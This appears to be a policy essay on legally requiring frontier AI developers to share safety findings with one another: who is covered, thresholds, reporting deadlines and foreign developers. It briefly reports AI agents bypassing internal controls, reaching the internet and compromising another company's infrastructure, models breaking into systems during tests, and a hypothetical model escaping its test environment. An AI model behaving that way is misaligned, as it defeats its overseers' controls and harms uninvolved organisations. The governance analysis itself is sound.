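# Mandatory information-sharing among frontier AI developers: who must disclose, and what

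## Who tells whom about frontier AI risks today

Proposals for mandatory information-sharing would legally require frontier AI developers to tell one another what they learn about dangers, failures and capabilities. Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, though each law defines the term differently. These companies often learn of a problem before anyone else. A team may find a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, catch someone trying to steal a model, or see a model under test break into a system it was supposed to leave alone. Other developers may have the same weakness and not know it.

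In July 2026 OpenAI said that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Anthropic also disclosed a 2026 episode in which Claude models broke into three companies' systems while it was testing the models' cybersecurity skills. Both companies told the public, but US law has no broad requirement that developers disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet led to concrete harm, as CNA noted in an explainer of 16 September 2026.

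### Sharing, reporting and responding

Debates about such events often confuse three activities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains how they differ. The Forum is an industry non-profit whose members are six large American companies.

Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Each party both gives and receives information, usually before any harm occurs. For example, one developer might tell another that a certain way of wording a request gets past its filters. Incident reporting is formally notifying a public authority that a defined event has occurred. It is one-way and usually required by law, as when a developer notifies a state agency that a model has broken out of its test environment. Incident response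 is containing the event and recovering from it, and the developer's own technical, legal and security teams do most of this work. In the same example, they cut off the model's network access and try to work out how it escaped.

The Forum wants rule-makers to treat these activities separately because a mechanism built for one may work badly for another. An agency can receive reports but have nobody who can act on them. If a reporting duty defines "incident" too broadly, serious cases can get lost among trivial ones.

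A legal duty to tell competitors does not fit neatly into this scheme. It resembles incident reporting because the law compels it, and information sharing because competitors receive the information. Developer-to-developer sharing means that one AI developer passes information to its competitors, directly or through a third body. Reporting to government means that a developer notifies a public authority, which may or may not pass the information on. A law can therefore require thorough reporting to government and still leave every other developer uninformed.

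### Where the information goes now

Developers' current disclosure duties are mostly to governments, though some are to the public. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has since January 2026 required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *United States*, a law-firm survey of November 2026. A safety framework is a company's written policy on how it finds, measures and limits catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has limited itself to internal risk-reporting channels and whistleblower protection.

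In the European Union, the AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Providers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). California's law requires developers to publish their frameworks, which produces a little developer-to-developer sharing because rivals can read them. But the frameworks mostly describe intended procedures, so competitors won't learn about recent failures from them.

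No federal law in the United States is aimed at frontier developers, though general rules cover some cases. CNA notes that listed companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, and that all 50 states have laws on notifying people whose personal data has leaked. A company that discovers alarming model behaviour in testing, with no leak and no effect on investors or consumers, may have no clear obligation to tell the public.

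Several federal bills would change this, but Congress had passed none of them when Tam wrote. Even developers' own proposals focus on reporting to government. Anthropic's draft bill would send reports of major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes five principles for legislation, none of which is a duty to warn rivals: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and pacing the frontier.

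As of 4 December 2026, no law in force appears to require frontier developers to share safety information with their competitors. Neither Tam's survey nor CNA's explainer lists such a duty in the United States, and the European framework duty that Stelling and colleagues describe requires disclosure only to the AI Office.

Frontier AI developers share risk information with each other voluntarily, mainly through an agreement signed by all members of the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* made it public in March 2025. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and recipients may use what they receive only for safety and security. To join the Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum's *Membership*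 page also lists a proven commitment to safety and a willingness to contribute as criteria.

Elon Musk's xAI, the chip maker Nvidia, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere are not members, and neither is any Chinese developer.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* stated that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), and improved safety protocols, among other material. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Its May brief credited the first year with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Both accounts come from the Forum itself, and neither gives the number of items shared, identifies a flaw that a member fixed as a result, or records how long a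 warning took to arrive. The most specific examples date from before the agreement, when the Forum alerted researchers at other firms to jailbreak findings from Anthropic and threat reports from OpenAI, which the two companies had already published. Members do share information under the agreement, but outsiders cannot tell how much they withhold.

Other voluntary arrangements appeared in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. In November ten AI companies and several governments joined the Paris call for AI safety and security, a non-binding text that promises more information sharing and early-warning systems for "serious cyber and AI control incidents", according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety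 declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* Meanwhile, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body, modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, as *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI take part in all three arrangements. xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord but do not belong to the Forum. Google and Meta belong to the Forum and signed the Accord, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that they did not sign the Paris call, while Mistral and Cohere signed only the call.

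### The case for compulsion

The argument that a legal duty to disclose would work better than voluntary sharing has four premises. First, what one developer learns about a danger is useful to others. Second, telling them burdens the developer in some way. Third, rivals gain much of the benefit and bear none of the burden. Fourth, a company gives its own losses and gains more weight than those of its competitors or the public. If all four hold, companies left to themselves will share less than would be best for everyone combined.

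Suppose, for illustration, that writing up a flaw and passing it on costs a developer 3 units, earns it 1 unit of goodwill, and saves each of five rivals 2 units. The six companies together gain 8 units (1 + 10 − 3), but the developer that shares loses 2, so it keeps quiet. More generally, let *s* be the sharer's own benefit, *c* its cost, and *b* the gain to each of *n* rivals. Sharing is worthwhile for the group but does not happen whenever *s* < *c* < *s* + *nb*. This is a public-good problem, because one company's use of a safety lesson doesn't leave less of it for others.

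*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer could use news of another's risks to revise its own safety thresholds, emergency plans, audits and customer screening. But the developer that discloses a risk needs engineers to write it up and lawyers to clear it, may face a lawsuit or a regulator's letter, and strengthens any rival that can then fix its own product with little effort. Companies also say they fear breaching competition law, though Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that American antitrust officials doubt companies need an exemption.

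The claim that a company gains little by sharing is easier to dispute. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company that publishes good safety methods attracts recruits and customers, and competitors then copy it. He runs one of the companies concerned, and his evidence is his own experience of hiring. Even if he is right, the incentive works best for methods a company is proud of, and disclosing a failed safeguard seems less likely to attract recruits. Some developers do publish failures, though. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or unauthorised model behaviour and said it would publish such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

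Kolt and colleagues propose changing these incentives without a legal duty, through a reciprocity rule under which only developers that contribute information receive any. A company that says nothing would lose access to what the others know, which raises *s*. This should work well on a developer with a lot to learn, but less well on one that believes it is ahead. A company could also share trivial information to keep its access. Developers that don't contribute would be left with whatever flaws they have.

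Disclosure also doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice found in its competitors' frameworks would have scored 54%. The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do in practice, but the gap is a problem for supporters of a duty to share. The frameworks were public and the companies had mostly not adopted one another's best ideas, so ignorance cannot have been the main obstacle. A duty to share would help most where a developer would act on the information, such as when it learns of a jailbreak that also works on its own model.

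The Forum's concern about compulsion is that it could undermine trust. The Forum argues in its brief that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" once participants fear a regulatory penalty, a competitive loss or legal liability. If taking part in a sharing forum can trigger a reporting obligation, companies will sensibly limit what they say there. An overly broad mandatory trigger may also discourage people from volunteering early signs of trouble, which the Forum thinks voluntary channels handle better.

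The Forum's members are among the companies that a duty to share would bind, and the brief contains no measurements of how much the threat of penalties reduces sharing. The effect is still believable to anyone who has watched lawyers edit an incident write-up. But it is an argument against punishing companies for what they share, rather than against compulsory sharing itself. A legislature could fine a developer for withholding a finding and also forbid regulators to use a shared finding against the company that disclosed it. The Forum's case is strongest for information that the law would struggle to extract, such as a half-formed suspicion or an odd test result that an engineer mentions to a counterpart she trusts.

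### The parts of a rule, and what it is for

An imaginary case can introduce the details that any duty to share information has to settle. A developer hires a contractor to attack its model, and the contractor finds a way around the safeguards against biological weapons. Nobody has exploited the flaw, so this is a near miss in the broad sense of an event that could have caused harm but did not.

Coverage is the test that decides which developers a duty binds, and so whether it binds this company. The disclosing unit is the level of organization that owes the duty and whose knowledge counts. It can be the corporate group, the legal entity, the laboratory, the team or the contractor. The choice of unit can decide the case. If the contractor's knowledge counts, the developer already knows on Friday, but if only the legal entity's counts, the developer knows nothing until someone there receives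 the contractor's report, perhaps three weeks later.

Scope is the kinds of information a developer must share, which might include the fact that a safeguard failed, the exact prompt, the fix, or all of them. The trigger is the event or finding that requires disclosure, and the reporting clock is the time a developer has to disclose it after learning of it. Disclosures may go through a clearing house, which collects reports, removes details that identify the source or are commercially sensitive, and passes on the rest. A use limit restricts what recipients may do with the information, such as using it only for safety work. A safe harbour is a legal promise not to punish sharing or reporting that meets stated conditions.

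The right settings depend on the purpose, and a sharing duty can serve at least three.

One purpose of sharing information is to learn from failures, as aviation does. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has proposed a pilot scheme for sharing AI failures and near misses "even if no actual harm has occurred", as reported in The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. Reports for this purpose should cover a wide range of incidents and reach many readers. Deadlines can be long, because a report is of little use until someone has worked out the cause. Reports can usually omit the company's name.

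Developers need to share technical details quickly to defend one another against misuse and theft. If a criminal group is trying the same jailbreak on five companies in turn, the first company to detect it needs to give the other four the details within hours or days. Those details would also help an attacker, so few people should see them.

A duty could also aim to weaken the incentive to race, the pressure on each developer to build stronger models faster because it fears that others will. Kolt and colleagues suggest that mandatory reporting of safety-evaluation results could deter developers from speeding up at the expense of safety. A rule with this aim would have to cover capabilities and perhaps plans, and someone would have to check the disclosures, since companies have reasons to exaggerate or hide their progress. This is also the information competitors would most want for commercial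 reasons. Kolt and colleagues would share details of current and upcoming training runs only with governments, and would share with other developers only information about risks, harms and safety measures.

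## Which developers the duty should cover

A law that makes AI developers warn one another has to specify which developers it covers. Lawmakers have tried four tests: how much computing power went into a model, what the model can do, how large the company is or how much it spends on research, and how people use the product. These tests cover different companies, and the choice among them matters more for a duty to share than for a duty to report to government, because a company that must share warnings will usually also receive its competitors' warnings.

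### What the tests measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and American laws mostly set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. More compute has tended to produce more capable models. A developer can also estimate the figure before training begins, so it knows early whether the law applies. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper comparing legal definitions, describes compute as easy to measure and verify. That is truest for the developer, since outsiders have to inspect the developer's records or make an estimate.

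Compute, however, is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for danger. A company with an efficient training method can build a dangerous model below the compute threshold, a problem the Carnegie Endowment (2025) also raises. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold will also capture more ordinary models. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. American export controls had the same problem in the 1990s. They defined supercomputers by theoretical operations per second, but ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the government had to keep raising it until the measure became obsolete.

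A capability test measures what a model can do, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. It handles efficient training better than a compute threshold does, because it covers even a small model that can do the dangerous thing. But nobody can run the test until the model exists, and good tests of general-purpose models are hard to build. California's legislature tried to combine capability with compute in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. The May 2024 version covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, plus any model likely to perform as well as one trained at that level in 2024. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the performance clause and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. Without the performance clause, the bill no longer covered efficient models below the compute threshold. The cost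 requirement would also have exempted models above the threshold once training them cost $100 million or less.

Revenue is the easiest figure to check, because companies already keep accounts and a regulator needs no knowledge of AI to read them. But a revenue threshold misses companies funded mainly by investors. A threshold based on research spending would cover those companies, but someone has to decide which salaries and computers count as AI research. If either threshold is fixed in dollars, it will cover more companies over time as prices rise and the industry grows.

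A test based on use would apply the duty according to who uses a product and for what. A company can count the customers of its own service, but not the people running downloaded copies of its model. The test also misses models that a company uses only internally. It can also cover too many companies. Texas's HB 1709, a bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required companies to write risk plans for AI systems that affect people's access to jobs, loans or insurance. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed a plan, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Such a test may suit a law about hiring, but in a duty to share model flaws, it would bind thousands of companies that know very little about the models they use.

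### The case for covering companies instead of models

The Texas example comes from *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which makes the most detailed argument for a company-level test. Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, wrote it with Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research into broadly capable AI in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

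Some argue that training compute predicts capability less well than it used to. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved mainly through reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and more computing time spent on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in SB 1047, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A company can also run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold.

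They add that compute is hard to define. Developers train models on text that other models have generated, and a law has to specify whether the compute used to generate it counts. Training runs can also fail and restart from a saved copy, so the law has to specify whether to count repeated training. Two states could set different rules, and a company near the threshold would prefer whichever method kept it below.

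Testing directly for dangerous properties would not solve the problem, in their view. Researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and these properties may appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. A company could also avoid being covered by the law by not testing. This last problem matters most for a sharing duty, because if developers had to warn their rivals only after finding that their own models were dangerous, the easiest way to comply would be to stop looking for danger.

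Ball and Ramakrishnan then point to risks that do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A company might own a capable agent with no knowledge of dangerous biology and a weaker model with that knowledge, and the two combined could be more dangerous than either alone. Rules that apply only to individual models would miss these risks.

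Finally, they argue that companies change more slowly than models, and that only five to ten companies in the United States are at the frontier. They compare AI with medicines and banking. Regulators approve medicines one by one because a pill does not become riskier after it leaves the factory, but they supervise a bank as a whole because the safety of an account depends on how the bank behaves later. An AI service that its developer keeps changing looks more like the bank account.

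Parts of this argument have weakened since 2025. The newer state laws count compute from reinforcement learning, though not the compute a model uses while answering questions. Questions about how to define compute matter mainly near the threshold, since a developer that used ten times the limit exceeds it under almost any counting method. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expect the most powerful models to pass any compute threshold lawmakers set now. If so, a threshold will eventually cover the leading companies, and its main fault will be covering too many others.

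Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that company size should decide who owes the duties, but the existence of risks outside any one model shows only that a company's duties should extend beyond its largest model. A law can use a model to identify which companies to cover, then regulate each company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss this hybrid and call it a sensible intermediate step.

A company would struggle to avoid the duty by splitting its spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. Courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and there are so few companies at the frontier that an attempt to hide would be obvious.

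Small companies with dangerous models are a harder problem because a spending test would miss them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this, but reply that the largest developers would still need rules of their own. That is true, but the small company's rivals would still get no warning. California's legislature likewise conceded in its 2025 law that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

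The opposite concern is that the duty could cover a large company whose models are harmless. The sample clause excludes research on narrow systems, so it would not cover a bank for building fraud detectors, but it would cover a retailer that spent $1.2 billion on a mediocre general-purpose model. Including the retailer by mistake in a reporting duty creates some paperwork, but including it in a sharing duty also gives it a list of its competitors' unfixed flaws.

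Other developers adapt another company's model. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, can add a dangerous skill or remove a safeguard for very little money. SB 1047 set a separate threshold for fine-tuning of at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, costing more than $10 million. New York's original law covered some models made by distillation, which uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The compute had to cost more than $5 million, according to an article on JD Supra. New York has since dropped that clause, so the companies best placed to discover what an adapted model can do often have no duty to disclose it.

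### What the laws in force say

California's SB 53 uses a hybrid of the kind Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. The statute, reproduced online as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has used or intends to use that much compute.

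A large frontier developer must also, "together with its affiliates", have had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. A developer with no revenue therefore counts as large if its parent's revenue exceeds $500 million. The definition has no geographical limit, so a foreign parent's revenue counts too.

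New York's RAISE Act now uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law, and the same definition of an affiliate. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts academic research by the state's accredited colleges and universities. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California has no equivalent exemption.

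Illinois's SB 315 also follows California. An engrossed version that predates the final act, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets the thresholds at 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, again including affiliates. Latham & Watkins gives the same figures for the act as passed.

All three states add up affiliates' revenue, but none explicitly does the same for their compute, so two sister companies might try to divide a training run between them. New York and Illinois make that harder by defining a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", a phrase that isn't in California's definitions. New York also requires large frontier developers to file ownership statements. A private company must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, which gives the regulator a way to trace affiliates.

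The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold, so affiliates' revenue doesn't matter. Its stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those that have "high impact capabilities" or that the European Commission decides have equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. For other models, the Commission considers the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), training data, test results and the number of users. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that a waiver is possible and quotes the Act's exclusion of models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

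California and New York require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but the clauses on fines in their laws name only large frontier developers. A company with an enormous model but little revenue faces no fine under those clauses if it fails to report. A sharing duty with the same structure would depend on the goodwill of the companies that a revenue test tends to miss.

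New York's first version would have dealt with such companies better. It defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million on compute in all, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act uses revenue instead. California also raised its revenue threshold, from $100 million in an earlier draft to $500 million, in response to opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The same amendments removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

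California's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Only the legislature can act on these recommendations, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold itself. A federal law could give an American agency a similar power, but Congress would need to grant it explicitly. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the rule that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so definitions issued without explicit authority would probably be easier to challenge, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

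### One set of companies under each test

Four imaginary companies show how much the tests differ in which developers they cover. The first is a listed retail group with $40 billion in revenue and an AI laboratory whose large model is mediocre. The second is a research start-up with no revenue and no outside users, but its efficient model is very good at breaking into computer systems. The third is an open-weight developer, which lets anyone download its model, and has $200 million in revenue. The fourth earns $800 million and fine-tunes the third company's model to find software flaws. The million-user threshold in the table is also invented for the example.

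| Test | Retail group | Start-up | Open-weight developer | Fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes (2 × 10²⁶) | No (6 × 10²⁵) | Yes (3 × 10²⁶) | No (2 × 10²⁴) |
| Model gives expert help with cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI research spending above $1 billion | Yes ($1.2 billion) | No ($400 million) | No ($900 million) | No ($60 million) |
| More than 1 million users | Yes (30 million) | No (none) | Cannot be counted | Yes (5 million) |
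| Large frontier developer under state law | Yes | No | No, too little revenue | No, too little compute |
| EU presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | No, not on the market | Yes | No, on its own compute |

The capability test covers exactly the three companies that the spending test leaves out. Lowering the spending threshold to $350 million would bring in the start-up and the open-weight developer, but the fine-tuner would still fall far below it. The fine-tuner would also fall outside SB 1047's test, because it used only a fifteenth of the extra compute required.

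The fine-tuner's status depends on whether the law counts the compute used to train the original model. The company itself used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the finished model took 3.02 × 10²⁶ in total. If the law counted that total, the company would be a large frontier developer, because its revenue is already high enough. California's wording suggests that the inherited compute does not count, since the developer itself must have used the compute, but the clause that includes the original training run makes this debatable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on others' models are not frontier developers. Fine-tuning is harder to classify because it changes the model itself.

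The open-weight developer is not a large developer under New York's amended law, but it would have been one under the original law if more than $100 million of its spending went to compute for frontier models.

A duty to share could cover any company that passes either the compute threshold or a spending threshold, with affiliates' figures added together. The compute threshold would cover the open-weight developer, and the spending threshold would add companies whose methods need less compute. A regulator could also have the power to add a named company, such as the fine-tuner, after outside evaluators find a dangerous capability. The EU has a useful precedent, because the Commission can act on an alert from a scientific panel without waiting for the developer to report on itself. The start-up is harder to cover because outside evaluators cannot test a model they have never seen, so the spending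 threshold has to be low enough to include it.

### Who should receive the warnings

Ball and Ramakrishnan see it as an advantage that a high spending threshold exempts small companies. That is right for a reporting duty, but a sharing duty also gives its members valuable information. A high threshold would then protect incumbents, because companies below it would have to rediscover flaws that their larger competitors had already fixed, and customers might treat membership as a sign of safety.

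Admitting every developer would make leaks more likely. Suppose each recipient of a warning has a 2% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, with five recipients and about 44% with 29. The 2% is invented, and real rates would vary, since a young company probably has weaker security than Google. But the risk grows with membership at any leak rate above zero. Crowell & Moring's projection of 200 models by 2030 suggests that membership based on a fixed compute threshold would keep growing, though not necessarily to 200, since one developer may have several models.

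The same arithmetic applies to adding one more company. Let *b* be the benefit of warning it, including the benefit to its users, *p* the chance that it leaks the warning, and *L* the harm a leak would cause. Adding the company raises the expected harm by at most *pL*, so the warning is worth sending whenever *b* > *pL*. Suppose *b* is 2 units, as in the earlier example of a flaw shared among rivals, and *p* is 2%. If a leak would cause 20 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.4 and the company should be told about the flaw. If the warning contains a way around safeguards against biological weapons, and a leak would cause 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 20 and the company should not get those details.

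No single list of companies will therefore suit every warning. A law can separate the duty to share information from the right to receive it. It could require many companies to disclose what they find, send routine warnings to all of them, and restrict the most dangerous details to companies that run an affected model and have adequate security. The start-up in the example would have to report its findings and would hear about common jailbreaks, but it would not automatically receive details of its competitors' most dangerous flaws.

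Companies that give more information than they receive will complain, and some may become less forthcoming. The law can reduce this unfairness by letting companies qualify for more information if they improve their security, and by letting companies below the threshold join if they accept the same duties. California already encourages developers to report incidents involving models below its compute threshold, though it offers them nothing in return. Competitors should not decide who is admitted. The Frontier Model Forum asks applicants for a proven commitment to safety, which is reasonable for a voluntary group but gives existing members too much discretion if the law makes membership valuable.

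Kolt and colleagues' reciprocity rule, under which only contributors receive information, also works differently when contribution is compulsory. A company that has found no flaws may have nothing to contribute, so it would be better to give access to any company that tests its models and discloses what it finds. A company that hides a flaw could then lose access as well as being fined.

### Foreign developers

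The existing laws also cover developers based outside the jurisdictions that passed them. Crowell & Moring reads the California, New York and Illinois rules as applying to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever it is based. The EU's rules apply to American companies that deploy models in the EU. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice but, as Kodama and Chen point out, it still has to show that it complies with the AI Act.

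If a sharing duty had the same reach, American companies would have to exchange warnings with any Chinese developer that had a sufficiently large model available in California. Ball and Ramakrishnan are quite uncertain how far regulation might erode any American lead over authoritarian rivals. Compulsory sharing with those rivals is the form of regulation most likely to make Congress fear for that lead.

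Leaving out foreign developers also carries risks, because people in the United States can use models from Mistral, Cohere and the Chinese developers, all of which are already outside the Frontier Model Forum. A flaw that lets criminals get around one of these models' safeguards exposes American users whether or not the developer hears about it. Warning the developer of an open-weight model may not be enough, because it can fix the next version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. The companies hosting those copies need the warning too, and many of them will be American.

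Reciprocity between countries would be a workable middle course. California lets developers meet its incident-reporting rule by following a designated federal rule that is equivalent or stricter. A sharing law could treat foreign rules the same way, so that a French developer would receive warnings if French or EU law required it to send comparable warnings that American companies could receive. Regulators would also need a way to check that the developer had disclosed what it knew and respected the limits on using what it received. The EU's AI Office could do this, but even European developers would not yet qualify, because they have no duty to warn competitors.

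Where no such arrangement exists, the United States could still require a foreign developer to send warnings as a condition of offering its model there, but limit the warnings it receives to those about flaws that put the public at immediate risk. This requirement would be hard to enforce against a company with no American office or assets. Such a company might publish its model's weights and leave others to host them, and then the hosts would be the only companies an American regulator could easily reach.

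## At what level of the company the duty applies

A law that covers Google still has to specify who at Google owes the duty. Alphabet owns Google, Google runs an AI laboratory called Google DeepMind, the laboratory has safety teams, and a safety team may hire outside evaluators to attack a model. The law could require any of these to disclose, or a named officer who signs for the company.

A statute that says only "the developer must report" can conflate three decisions lawmakers have to make: who is liable if nobody reports, whose knowledge starts the reporting clock, and whether the report breaks down the facts by company, model or deployment. A deployment is one particular use of a model, such as a customer-service chatbot or a coding agent that only employees use. The three answers need not match, so a parent company could be liable for failing to report what a contractor knew about a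 single deployment.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) settles each point separately in its crash-reporting rules for automated vehicles. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) makes each listed company liable, treats information from almost any source as the company's knowledge, and requires the company to report facts about each crash.

### When the clock starts

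The disclosure deadline depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. Suppose a model gets out of its test environment on day 0, and the contractor testing it logs the event that day. The laboratory's safety team reads the log on day 12 and recognises what happened. The legal department hears about it on day 30.

| Whose knowledge starts the clock | Learns on | Due under a 15-day rule | Due under a 5-day rule |
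|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Day 0 | Day 15 | Day 5 |
| Safety team | Day 12 | Day 27 | Day 17 |
| Legal department | Day 30 | Day 45 | Day 35 |

Here the starting point matters more than the length of the deadline. A five-day deadline that starts when the lawyers find out puts the report on day 35, 20 days later than a 15-day deadline that starts when the contractor finds out. Under the five-day rule, a company could delay the report further by telling its lawyers later.

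Courts have dealt with this problem before. In *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission*, a 1995 appeal from New Zealand, two investment managers bought a large stake in a listed company without telling their own board. The law required a holder to disclose such a stake once it knew of it. The Privy Council in London held that the managers' knowledge was the company's knowledge, because otherwise a board could avoid the duty by ignoring what its managers bought. American courts also generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. Under that approach, the safety team's knowledge would count, and the report would be due by day 27. It is less certain whether the contractor's knowledge would count, so the statute should specify this.

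NHTSA goes further than the courts. Under its order, a company has notice of a crash when it receives information from any internal or external source, including vehicle data, a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. It then has five calendar days to report a serious crash, but it can send the information it has and update the report the following month. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA declined some commenters' request for independent verification of the reports, partly because it wants reports while the evidence is fresh.

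That works for a regulator, which can set aside a doubtful report. It would work less well if every unverified claim went straight to competitors, because five companies might each spend a week investigating a rumour. An early notice could go to a clearing house first, then to competitors once the developer has confirmed the basic facts or a short time limit has run out.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) deadline starts much later. CNA notes that a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident only if it determines that the incident is material to investors. It then has four business days to do so. The SEC's rule forbids unreasonable delay in making that determination. In the example, if the lawyers decided on day 40, a Monday, that the incident was material, the company would have until Friday, day 44. If they decided it was immaterial, the company would never have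 to disclose it. This makes sense for protecting investors, since a small incident may not affect the share price. But a competitor whose model has the same weakness is in danger whether or not the incident matters to the first company's shareholders.

Counting the deadline from the contractor's log also causes problems, because the contractor logged the event on day 0 but may not have understood it. An automated test can produce thousands of transcripts overnight, and nobody will read most of them. If an unread line counts as knowledge, the safety team has only three days left when it first understands the event. If the team had taken until day 16, the company would have broken the law before anyone knew there was something to report. Developers might respond by keeping fewer logs.

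If the clock starts only when a person understands the event, though, developers can delay it by leaving the logs unread. A law could instead start the clock when a person or an automated monitor first identifies facts that would meet the trigger if true. It could also require contractors and developers to review their test logs within, say, three days. Someone in the example would then have to recognise the event by day 3, and the report would be due by day 18.

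### Parent companies and subsidiaries

If only the subsidiary that trained a model is liable, the corporate group can leave that subsidiary with too little money to pay a fine. Placing the duty on the parent company prevents this. A senior officer of the parent would sign the report, and the parent would be treated as knowing whatever anyone in the group knew. The group couldn't hide information by moving staff between subsidiaries, though it might still do so by moving the work to a joint venture that the parent doesn't control.

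The difficulty is that collecting what the group knows would be expensive. The imaginary retail group in the previous section would need a way for every shop, warehouse and call centre to pass on complaints about its chatbot. Head office would also have to report on systems that few people there understand.

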